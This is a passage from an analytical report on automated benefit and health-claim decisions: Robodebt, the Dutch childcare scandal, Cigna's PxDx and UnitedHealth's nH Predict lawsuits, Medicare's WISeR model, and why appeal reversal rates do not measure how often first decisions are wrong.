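The National Ombudsman had criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017, but the scandal did not become widely known until 2018. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called it an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned a month later. By June 2021 about 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000. Amnesty International objected that the fixed payment did not reflect individual circumstances and included nothing specifically for discrimination.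 The separate assessment of larger individual losses was still unfinished in 2025.

It is not known how many of these families came to the authorities' attention through the risk score. Amnesty International presents the model as only one part of the scandal.

### Bad rules, missing review and failed review

One way to separate the causes of harm is to imagine each system with a conscientious reviewer who has the full file and enough time, and who follows the agency's instructions. Any harm that this reviewer would not have prevented came from the instructions.

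Most of Robodebt's false debts would have remained even if staff had handled every case. When the scheme started in 2015, staff handled the cases and used the same income averaging when recipients did not respond. The calculation was unlawful, so it produced unlawful debts even when a caseworker carried it out correctly. The online phase, which began in July 2016, removed the manual step before an averaged debt was calculated. The department required a manual step again from early 2017, but the government did not stop raising debts on averages alone until November 2019. This timing suggests that a lack of human review was not the only reason Robodebt failed.

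Other errors did depend on the lack of staff checks. When the online system failed to match two versions of an employer's name, it could count the same earnings twice. An officer who opened the file would have had a good chance of noticing two seemingly identical jobs, and no policy required the department to charge people for both.

The lack of human review probably did the most damage in Michigan's fully automated cases. One question about how Martin's employer paid her would have resolved the mismatch in her case. But the method was also at fault. When the agency rechecked cases that involved staff, it found that in 72% of the reversals it had averaged wages that employers reported by the quarter. Suppose a woman earned $3,900 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging gives her $300 in every week, including the seven in which she earned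 nothing, so she appears to have hidden her wages. Robodebt made the same error over a longer period. In Michigan, employees could have asked for a claimant's last day of work, but they did not stop the error. The agency's figures don't show whether they failed to notice it or were following instructions.

The Dutch authorities had people examine the selected files, so a lack of reviewers was seldom the problem. Review failed because reviewers could label a parent a fraudster however trivial the mistake, and many parents who had acted in good faith received that label. The demand to repay the whole benefit came from the recovery rule, and a reviewer who correctly found a €100 shortfall would still have triggered it. The finding of intent involved no review, even though civil servants carried out the process around it by hand.

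Even if reviewers had decided every case correctly, the discrimination would have remained, because parents without Dutch nationality would have been more likely to lose their payments while they waited for a decision.

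## What company documents and court records show about US health insurers

The Robodebt royal commission could question officials and read the government's internal papers. Outsiders learn about private insurers' reviews mostly from leaked documents and lawsuits, which vary in reliability. A complaint contains only the plaintiffs' allegations. If the company asks for an early dismissal, the judge generally assumes that these are true and considers whether the company would then have broken the law. A company's own admissions and the documents it must hand over before trial are stronger evidence, but the public may not see the documents for years.

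Patients have brought two such cases against Cigna and UnitedHealth, and in each they want to represent everyone in the same position (a class action). As of the latest filings, from August and September 2026, neither court had ruled on the merits.

### Matching codes at Cigna

A medical claim includes a procedure code for what the doctor did and a diagnosis code for the reason. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna used these codes in a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna listed the tests and treatments it would accept for particular conditions, and software compared each claim with the list.

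Suppose the list accepts a nerve test for diabetes but not for dizziness. The software would approve the test for a patient with diabetes and propose refusing it for a patient with dizziness. It compares only the codes, so it would not take into account any good reason for the test that the second patient's doctor may have written in the medical notes.

In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", although PxDx matches codes by a fixed rule, which is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word. Cigna admitted using PxDx to decide whether certain services were medically necessary. It also admitted using PxDx on claims from two of the plaintiffs and then refusing to pay for some of the services.

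The two sides disagree about what Cigna's medical directors did next. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," said one former Cigna doctor, who said it took ten seconds to do 50 claims. Alan Muney, whose team built the system, also said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

Cigna gave a different account in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), in which both sides summarised their case. It said that directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information from the claim, and approved the refusal if they agreed that the service was unnecessary. A refusal can leave the patient with the bill, but Cigna points out that PxDx applies after treatment, so it does not stop anyone from getting care.

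### How long a director could have spent

ProPublica's reporters saw internal records showing that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 payment requests through PxDx in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna told the court that discovery would show the 1.2-second figure to be inaccurate, but did not give another. In its formal answer, Cigna also denied the allegation that contains the number of refusals and the average time.

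Even without the disputed time figure, the number of refusals limits how long the reviews could have taken. According to the internal records, one medical director refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, which had 41 weekdays. If the director had worked eight hours on each weekday and done nothing else, the reviews could have averaged just under ten seconds per claim.

Ten seconds may be enough to compare two codes with a policy, which the software had already done. A director who saw only the codes and the policy might notice that the software had applied the wrong policy, but could not find a reason for the test if it was recorded only in the patient's notes. Participants in the Swiss experiment had the same difficulty when they checked a prediction against the profile behind it. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims lacked basic details such as the patient's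 gender.

The records do not show how often directors overrode the system. Former doctors said that the figures count only refusals, so they would omit any claim that a director overrode the system to approve. ProPublica also could not establish how many claims the system approved.

Cigna measured its medical directors' speed and sent them a monthly scorecard with the number of PxDx cases they had handled. The scorecard was not necessarily a quota, but Lipsky would have expected staff to adjust their work to whatever managers counted.

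### Why Cigna did not review each claim by hand

Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse screened the claim before a medical director reviewed it. Many tests cost about the same, so it was often cheaper to pay for them, but PxDx made refusals much cheaper to process.

In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to the list. At the time, it paid every claim for this test without review. A company presentation estimated that PxDx would refuse more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal, and Cigna added the test. At even $200 each, careful reviews of 17,800 claims would have cost $3.56 million, more than the estimated savings.

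Nobody had read these claims under the old arrangement either, and Cigna had probably been paying for some unnecessary tests. The new system meant that some patients would have to pay for tests they needed. Muney defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and argued that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unneeded care. That may be true of many of the refusals, but the estimated saving would also include money from tests that were wrongly refused.

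Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. At that rate, people would appeal about 890 of the 17,800 nerve test refusals.

One patient, the physician Nick van Terheyden, did appeal after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The second Cigna doctor had apparently consulted the records too, so more time and information were not enough to correct the error when that doctor applied an unreasonable standard of medical necessity.

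### Whether pushing a button counts as a decision

In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case against Cigna to continue. The plaintiffs had health cover through their employers. ERISA, the federal law on employer benefit plans, lets members sue an administrator that breaks the plan's terms. Their plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its directors did decide, because they were the ones using PxDx.

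Judge Drozd rejected a reading of the plan that would let an algorithm decide claims "so long as a medical director pushes the button", as quoted in Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He found that this reading conflicted with the plan's plain language and was an abuse of discretion.

He also let a claim proceed under a California law that reserves such refusals for licensed health professionals. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), he reasoned that, as alleged, doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm. But at that stage he had to accept the 1.2-second figure as true. If the evidence supports Cigna's account, the court will have to decide whether a doctor who takes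 a quick look at the codes and the policy has personally made the decision.

The judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. He allowed them to try again, but they chose not to. The remaining dispute is therefore about how Cigna decided claims. The plaintiffs could win an order changing Cigna's procedures without the court deciding whether any of their tests were medically necessary.

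Three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, could not continue with the claims about PxDx. A Cigna medical officer declared that PxDx refusals always come with a separate letter, and that Cigna had sent no such letter for these three. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna often conceals its use of PxDx, but they offered no evidence for this. Their difficulty shows how little patients can learn from a refusal about how their claim was reviewed.

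By late August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had begun questioning its witnesses jointly with those in a similar Connecticut case, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides asked the judge to set a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs' request to represent a class, with the final brief on that request to follow in March 2027. The trial was then scheduled for 30 November 2027.

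Cigna says a class action is unsuitable because its policies, and so its reasons for denying claims, differ from one service to another. The plaintiffs reply that Cigna put all the claims through the same process, without a physician deciding any of them individually. If a court accepts the plaintiffs' argument, the lack of individual review will be a reason to decide thousands of cases together.

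### Predicted days at UnitedHealth

The case against UnitedHealth concerns Medicare Advantage plans, which are private health plans that the US government pays to provide Medicare benefits. The company used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how many days of care a patient would need after leaving hospital. The tool came from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in May 2020 for more than $1 billion.

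UnitedHealth said it had used the tool since July 2019, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March. In a declaration, the company said it used the tool only for skilled nursing facilities, which provide nursing and rehabilitation, and not for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals.

An insurer can decide whether to cover this care before the patient arrives or during the stay. If it decides during the stay to end coverage, the patient receives a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage and must leave, appeal or pay. Care coordinators, who deal with patients and facilities, and medical directors both help decide whether to issue these notices. UnitedHealth told the court that the two groups totaled thousands of current and former employees.

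Gene Lokken, whose estate is the lead plaintiff in the class action, went into hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. UnitedHealth Group admits in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that he was receiving physical therapy in early July, that it received appeals on his behalf, and that it did not cover his care after the refusal. It denies nearly everything the plaintiffs allege about the tool's role in such decisions, including their claim of a 90% error rate, which they base on appeals.

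### A target tied to the prediction

The health news outlet STAT reported, based on internal documents, that UnitedHealth managers had set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* relays STAT's report. No court has yet made a finding about the goal.

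The goal's effect depends on whether it applied to each patient or to an employee's average. Suppose the tool predicts 20 days for each of 50 patients, whose real needs average 20 days but follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five days. A stay within 1% of the prediction would have to be within five hours of it. Only about 3% of patients would need a stay that close to the prediction, so a goal applied to each patient would almost always conflict with what the patient needed.

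Staff have a little more room when the goal applies to an average. The 50 patients have 1,000 predicted days between them, so the goal allows 990 to 1,010. A coordinator could let one patient stay ten days longer, or give ten patients an extra day each, but would then have to offset any further extensions with shorter stays. The caseworkers in Pokharel's model faced a similar choice when they had a limited number of overrides.

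Even with these unbiased predictions, chance differences between patients would push the average need of a 50-patient caseload outside the 1% range nearly four times in five. The standard deviation of that average is 5/√50, or about 0.7 days, while the goal allows a difference of only 0.2 days. A coordinator who always met the goal would therefore be adjusting some patients' care to match the forecast.

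As STAT described it, the goal ruled out stays much shorter than predicted as well as longer ones. But UnitedHealth pays for extra days, so it has more reason to worry about long stays. The plaintiffs will need evidence of how managers responded when employees missed the goal in each direction.

### The Senate's figures

In October 2024, the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how Medicare Advantage insurers handled care after a hospital stay. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota summarised the report as finding that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for such care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

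The increase fits the plaintiffs' account, but it doesn't show that the tool caused the refusals. UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures along with its software, and the pandemic, which began the following year, may have changed which patients sought this care. Isolating the tool's effect would require comparing similar patients whose reviewers did and did not see a prediction. UnitedHealth also says it does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals, so if refusals rose just as much there, the tool is unlikely to be the main cause.

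A higher refusal rate does not prove that the additional refusals were wrong. The judge cited the Senate report to explain why older documents were relevant, and did not have to decide whether the report's figures were correct.

### What UnitedHealth says the tool does

UnitedHealth calls nH Predict a "guide". It told the court that the plaintiffs start from a "faulty premise", because the tool does not make coverage decisions. The company wanted the first stage of the lawsuit to settle whether nH Predict had replaced physician medical directors in the named plaintiffs' cases.

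Both sides could be partly right. A physician may have signed every refusal after a coordinator had spent days steering each case towards the predicted discharge date. The recommendation, the notes and the prediction in the physician's file would then all agree. Formally, the decision would be the physician's, and the physician may even have read the file carefully.

One way to test the company's account would be to count how often UnitedHealth's medical directors approved a stay longer than predicted when the facility's own doctors wanted one. If they seldom did, someone would still have to recheck the patients' records, because the treating doctors might have asked for more time than the patients needed, and facilities earn more from longer stays.

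### Why the contract claim survived

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. He let the breach of contract claim continue, along with a related claim that UnitedHealth had not dealt with its members fairly and in good faith.

These claims survived because UnitedHealth's Evidence of Coverage, the document that sets out the terms of a member's plan, stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. A court can decide whether UnitedHealth kept that promise without deciding what Medicare requires. Tunheim later confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of this document.

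The plaintiffs' rights in both lawsuits therefore depend partly on what an insurer chose to promise. If UnitedHealth had written that it might use software to decide claims, this contract claim would be much harder to bring, even if its staff had worked the same way. Protection would then have to come from regulators or Medicare's own appeals.

### What the March 2026 order opened

The court had already refused to limit the first stage of discovery to the named plaintiffs. This mattered because a pattern across many patients is harder to dismiss than one patient's file, which may contain a physician's signature and a plausible reason even if review was a formality.

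On 9 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce much of what the plaintiffs had asked for, though with limits.

| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Claims handling | Policies and training for skilled nursing claims since January 2017 | Policies for facilities where it does not use nH Predict |
| The tool | Documents on its design, goals and use, and the names of its developers | Source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
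| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle this care, and on projected savings | The wider group's revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Documents on government inquiries into its use of AI for this care | Internal inquiries into other algorithms |
| Staff incentives | Documents on evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |

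UnitedHealth had offered incentive documents only for medical directors who handled skilled nursing claims. Elkins also required them for care coordinators, who would probably feel the effects of a target first. The documents go back to 2017, so the plaintiffs can compare how managers judged staff before and after the tool arrived. If the 1% goal existed, it should appear in these documents, along with any consequences for missing it.

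She also ordered the company to hand over records of its internal AI Review Board's oversight of nH Predict. The plaintiffs may learn from these records how often the predictions were wrong, if the board measured it. If it didn't, they can argue that the company had no basis for trusting the tool. But without the data and source code, their own experts will find it difficult to test the predictions directly.

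Elkins left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. She described this as an argument about the merits, for the parties to address later.

### Putting a price on the promised review

The company was due to hand over these documents by 29 April, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) gave it a short extension. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set 14 September as the deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence on whether the case could proceed as a class action.

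The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid for their insurance because UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of the review it had promised. Suppose a member paid $40 a month for a plan with a physician's review but would have paid only $35 for the same plan without one. The member would lose $60 a year, even without ever making a claim. On this theory, the plaintiffs could measure their loss without proving that each refusal was wrong, but they would have to show what the review was worth to members.

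UnitedHealth wanted to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally bars customers from suing over a price that a company has filed with a regulator. Medicare Advantage insurers submit bids to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. The plaintiffs objected that the deadline for new defences had passed more than a year earlier and that the company had known about their theory since 2023. They also wanted to find out whether UnitedHealth had told regulators about the practice, because an earlier Minnesota ruling had rejected the defence where an insurer had not disclosed what it was doing.

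Elkins allowed the change on 1 September and moved the plaintiffs' expert deadline to 14 October, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). UnitedHealth filed its amended answer three days after her ruling. The company noted that the court had not certified a class and argued that it should not.

### Paying vendors from Medicare's savings

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has also begun using private companies and AI for prior authorization. Its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model started on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model* lists the companies as Cohere Health, Genzeon, Humata Health, Innovaccer, Virtix Health and Zyter. Cohere Health also supplies the insurer whose scoring system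 the NAIC described.

KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* notes that CMS postponed two of the model's selected services, which together made up less than 1% of traditional Medicare spending on the services in the model. CMS says doctors and hospitals can choose whether to request approval in advance. But the vendors also carry out medical reviews before Medicare pays, so a provider that treats a patient without approval is less certain to be paid.

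The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that each vendor receives a percentage of demonstrated savings. CMS believes this will not encourage vendors to refuse requests, because their incentive is to make the right decision the first time and explain it clearly and promptly. CMS says it will monitor refusals, and it can cut a vendor's payment or remove the vendor from the model if it finds deficiencies.

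Whether this is enough depends on how often CMS finds wrong refusals and what it does about them. Suppose a vendor receives a share *s* of the savings, a refused procedure would have cost *C*, and CMS detects a wrong refusal with probability *d* and charges a penalty *F*. Leaving aside appeals and the cost of the review, a wrong refusal pays the vendor if

*sC* > *dF*.

If the vendor's share were 10% (an invented figure), it would gain $500 by refusing a $5,000 procedure. If CMS catches one in every 20 wrong refusals, the penalty for each one caught has to exceed $10,000 to make wrong refusals unprofitable on average. Losing the whole contract could cost the vendor much more, but that threat works only if the vendor expects CMS to carry it out.

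A vendor's payment depends on how much overall spending falls, so the vendor may also benefit when doctors stop requesting a service. Some of those services would have been wasteful and others useful, but neither kind would appear among the refusals that CMS monitors.

CMS says a qualified human clinician must review every refusal, according to EFF, a digital rights group. That requirement does not settle how much reading counts as a review, which is also the dispute in the Cigna case. EFF has sued for government records about the model because the public knows little about the AI systems the vendors use.

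Early results show longer waits for approval. Senator Cantwell's office published figures from the University of Washington's medical system, dated April 2026, showing that urgent approvals had gone from taking one day to 15–20 days, and standard approvals from three days to 15–20 days. In a survey by the Washington State Hospital Association, approvals that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks.

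These figures come from one state and from hospitals, which lose income when Medicare delays or refuses a procedure. They may partly reflect problems with a new system. CMS was still working to open the vendors' online portals by 5 January, four days after the launch, and its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* promised corrective action where necessary. The figures also cannot show whether clinicians correct the software's errors. Approvals could be slow because clinicians read every record, or because requests wait in a queue before someone signs them in seconds.

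An independent recheck of a sample of each vendor's decisions would settle this if CMS also had the software's original recommendations. CMS may not have long to arrange one. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that the model could be repealed after a determination by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

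## What appeals, audits and surveys show about first decisions

Until someone rechecks a sample of decisions, whether in WISeR or at a private insurer, the public has to judge refusals mainly by what happens on appeal. An appeal gives a second opinion on the first decision, but only for refusals that someone challenged. The reversal rate may therefore differ from the share of all refusals that were wrong, though people often quote it as if the two were the same.

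### From reversals to errors

Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, patients appeal 100 of the refusals, and the appeals body reverses 80, a reversal rate of 80%. If the appeals body decides every case correctly, 80 of the 100 appealed refusals were wrong. Nobody has examined the other 900, so the total number of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 80 (8%), if all of those were right, to 980 (98%), if all of them were wrong.

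More generally, let *a* be the share of refusals that people appeal and *r* the reversal rate. The share of refusals that were wrong, *w*, then lies in the range

*ar* ≤ *w* ≤ 1 − *a*(1 − *r*).

The width of this range is 1 − *a*, the share of refusals that nobody appealed. A higher reversal rate moves the range up without narrowing it.

Treating the 80% as an error rate assumes that the 900 unexamined refusals were wrong as often as the 100 appealed ones. They may have been wrong less often, because a doctor who knows a request was weak has little reason to spend time on an appeal. But patients who are too ill or confused to appeal may have cases as good as those of patients who do.

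A reversal doesn't always mean the first reviewer made a mistake. If the doctor sends a missing test result with the appeal, the patient should get the treatment, but the refusal may have been reasonable on the original file. Appeal reviewers also make mistakes, as when a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal of van Terheyden's blood test.

### What Medicare's figures allow

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests, 7.7% of the total. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed. Because the other 88.5% of refusals were not appealed, the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 9% to 98%, even if every appeal was decided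 correctly.

The table shows the same calculation for other Medicare figures. The traditional Medicare figures also come from KFF. The figures for care after a hospital stay come from the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), which examined 19 large Medicare Advantage insurers.

| Refusals | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Possible share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
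| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9–98% |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17–99% |
| Medicare Advantage, rehabilitation hospitals, June 2024 | 31% | 43% | 13–82% |
| Medicare Advantage, long-term care hospitals, June 2024 | 36% | 36% | 13–77% |
| Traditional Medicare, ambulance transport, 2022 | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5–86% |
| Traditional Medicare, hospital outpatient services, 2022 | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1–95% |
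| Traditional Medicare, medical equipment, 2022 | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1–99% |

In traditional Medicare, appeals over medical equipment succeeded more than twice as often as appeals over ambulance transport. But so few people appealed equipment refusals that appeals revealed errors in only about 1% of them, compared with 5% of ambulance refusals. The ranges of possible error rates overlap so much that either service could have had the higher rate.

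The newest figures, for 2025, are even less informative. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that large Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of standard (non-urgent) requests and reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed. The drop from 80.7% is not evidence that first decisions improved, because the new figures cover only the six largest insurers and leave out urgent requests. Insurers also didn't have to publish the number of appeals, so nobody can calculate even a wide range for the error rate. An insurer that reports reversing 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

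Refusal rates are hard to compare too. Some insurers exempt doctors whose requests they nearly always approve, a practice known as "gold carding". The requests that remain are weaker on average, so the refusal rate can rise even if reviewers judge requests exactly as before.

### Why an insurer reverses its own refusal

In Medicare Advantage, the insurer itself decides the first appeal. If it upholds the refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) explains that being overruled by this reviewer harms the plan's star rating, Medicare's quality score for the plan. An insurer may therefore reverse a refusal it still believes was right.

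Neither Medicaid plans run by private insurers nor plans on the federal insurance Marketplace have such automatic independent review. The Medicaid plans reversed 47% of appealed refusals in 2025, and the Marketplace plans reversed 43%. HHS OIG has suggested that the prospect of independent review leads Medicare Advantage insurers to look more closely at first appeals. If so, their higher reversal rate partly reflects this closer review and doesn't necessarily mean that their first decisions were worse.

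According to *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026), insurers refused about 13,500 of 109,400 requests for nursing facility admission, received 2,445 appeals and reversed 2,313 of those refusals (95%). UnitedHealth received 42% of the appeals and reversed the refusal in 99.7% of them, upholding about three out of roughly 1,000. The article attributes the overall result mostly to UnitedHealth, but the other insurers together still reversed about 91% of the refusals appealed to them.

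HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* concluded that insurers had initially refused some patients medically necessary care. This conclusion is hard to dispute. A nursing facility stay cost traditional Medicare an average of $16,000 in 2023, so insurers would be unlikely to reverse over 2,000 refusals in a month if nearly all the refusals had been sound. But a company that reverses 99.7% of its appealed refusals may have stopped judging the appeals one by one, so its reversals are weak evidence about any particular patient.

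Only 3% of Medicare Advantage appeals at the second, independent stage succeeded in 2022, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *More Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Are Filing Appeals*. The reversal rate at the first stage, where insurers review their own refusals, is above 80%. Critics and defenders of the programme could therefore each quote a figure that suits them. The gap between the stages could arise because insurers reverse the refusals they expect to lose and defend the rest, although the two stages also deal with different mixes of services.

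### The alleged 90% error rate

The best-known figure in the lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict tool is also a reversal rate. The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) begins by alleging that UnitedHealth knows the model "has a 90% error rate". The basis for this appears only in paragraph 38, which cites no data. The plaintiffs state there "upon information and belief" that insurers or judges reverse more than 90% of refusals on appeal. Lawyers use that phrase for something their clients believe but don't know at first hand.

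The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. That number comes from a KFF study of Marketplace plans in 2021, which did not cover Medicare Advantage. If both numbers were right, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere between 0.18% and 99.98%.

The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) repeats the 90% figure and adds, citing a senator's statement at a hearing, that more than 80% of prior authorization refusals are reversed on appeal. It also alleges that UnitedHealth usually doesn't contest appeals that reach a judge. That would help explain why so few cases get to the last stage of appeal, but it weakens the evidence for the error rate, because if UnitedHealth didn't contest an appeal, no judge found that the refusal was wrong.

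The plaintiffs' appeals had mixed results. Glennette Kell, whose leg was immobilised after emergency surgery, won an appeal to an independent reviewer in September 2023 and lost another appeal to the same organisation 13 days later. Carol Clemens lost her appeal and, according to the complaint, fell at home three days after leaving the nursing facility. A patient who loses an appeal may still have needed the care, although Clemens's fall does not prove that the reviewer was wrong.

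UnitedHealth Group says that the 90% figure appears to relate to the whole Medicare Advantage market, including other companies' plans.

Even a reliable error rate for refusals would not show how often nH Predict is wrong. Staff could wrongly end a patient's coverage after 14 days even if the tool had correctly predicted that the patient needed 20. To test the tool, someone would have to compare its predictions with the care that patients turned out to need, including patients who never received a refusal.

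HHS OIG has since published a better-supported figure, finding that insurers reversed 97% of the appealed nursing facility refusals issued by naviHealth, which developed nH Predict. This supports the suspicion that many of naviHealth's refusals were unsound, but it too covers only appealed cases. It also concerns requests for admission, while much of the lawsuit is about patients whose coverage ended during a stay. Nor does it show what part the software played.

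### Rechecking a random sample

A random audit doesn't depend on who appeals, because every refusal has a known chance of being checked. HHS OIG published one in 2022, using a random sample of 250 prior authorization refusals and 250 payment refusals that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. After the auditors excluded ineligible cases, 247 prior authorization refusals and 183 payment refusals remained, according to Mondaq's *HHS OIG Report on Prior Authorizations Under Medicare Advantage*. Coding experts examined every file, and physicians read the medical records in some of them.

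HHS OIG found that 13% of the refused prior authorization requests had met Medicare's coverage rules, as had 18% of the refused payments. The Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Advantage Plans Wrongly Denied Prior Auth, Payment Requests, Fed Report Shows* gives the projected totals for prior authorization as 1,631 of nearly 12,300 refusals in the week studied, or almost 85,000 over a year at the same rate. A simple random sample of 247 cases would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. HHS OIG sampled separately from different groups of refusals, so its exact margin would differ.

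The reversal rate on appeal can be a misleading measure of how often insurers refuse wrongly. According to KFF, people appealed 7.5% of refusals in 2019, and insurers reversed more than 80% of those. That is about six times the 13% error rate the auditors found for the same year.

Combining the two sources gives a rough estimate. Out of 1,000 refusals, the audit implies that 130 were wrong. People would have appealed 75, and insurers would have reversed about 60. If all 60 were among the 130 wrong ones, the other 70 were among the 925 refusals that nobody appealed, an error rate of 7.6% for that group. On these figures, people with good cases were much more likely to appeal, but more than half of the wrong refusals still stood.

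The auditors also examined why the refusals were wrong, which an appeal count cannot show. HHS OIG (2022) found that some insurers had applied clinical criteria that were not in Medicare's rules, and others had asked for more documents when the file already contained enough. Human error caused most of the wrong payment refusals in the sample, so having a person handle the claim did not guarantee accuracy. A more careful reviewer would also not have corrected a refusal based on the insurer's own stricter criteria if the insurer had told reviewers to apply them.

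These results describe past practice. Since 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria where those are fully established, and many have changed their software. In its June 2026 reports, HHS OIG counted requests, refusals and appeals but did not recheck the case files. It plans to review a sample of case files on care after a hospital stay.

Pifer Parduhn (2026) reported in November, in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*, that UnitedHealth's audit of itself found minor problems in how the company develops its medical policies but did not evaluate how it applies them. In Power's terms, the company audited its system of checks and left out the decisions.

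### What insurers and patients report

Surveys cover some things that appeals and audits miss. The state regulators' survey described earlier shows what insurers were already using AI for, but not how many errors their physicians correct.

In a July 2025 KFF poll, 24% of insured adults said their insurer had delayed a service, treatment or medication in the past two years, and about seven in ten have told KFF that prior authorization is a burden. These answers describe patients' experience, but they do not measure how often insurers decide wrongly, because a justified refusal can also be a burden. Surveys of physicians, such as those by the American Medical Association, have a similar limit. Doctors know when an insurer refuses their request and often have a well-informed view of whether the refusal was right, but they seldom see what the software proposed or how long the reviewer spent on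 the file.

### The records that would settle it

Appeals leave out the cases where human review worked, because a patient has nothing to appeal when a reviewer turns a proposed refusal into an approval. So the reversal rate could be the same whether reviewers catch nearly every error or none, as with the two invented Michigan offices. Even HHS OIG's random audit sampled only refusals that remained after whatever review the insurer gave them.

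To calculate a correction rate, auditors would need a random sample of everything the software proposed to refuse, including requests that a reviewer then approved. Say they draw 400 proposed refusals and independent clinicians find that 60 were wrong. If reviewers had already approved 45 of those 60, the correction rate is 75%. The auditors would also have to check whether reviewers had approved any of the other 340 by mistake, and draw a separate sample to find errors among the automatic approvals.

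Insurers and their vendors hold the two most important records, the software's original output and the log of what the reviewer did. Hospitals and doctors hold the full medical record. CMS mostly has totals for each insurer's contracts. This year it began a voluntary pilot to collect figures by type of service, which it expects to make compulsory in 2027. KFF thinks the data will take several years to appear.

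HHS OIG wants CMS to also collect data on each request, including which contractor handled it. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. As HHS OIG and KFF describe them, neither proposal would record what the software recommended before a person looked at the case. HHS OIG could ask for those recommendations in its planned review of case files, but it would also need to sample approvals to find the errors that reviewers had caught.

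## What the law counts as human review

Auditors who obtained the software's recommendations and the reviewers' logs would still need a legal standard to judge them by. Some laws restrict decisions made "solely" by software, which leaves open how much a person must do for the restriction not to apply. Others specify who must make the decision, and a few specify what that person must review first.

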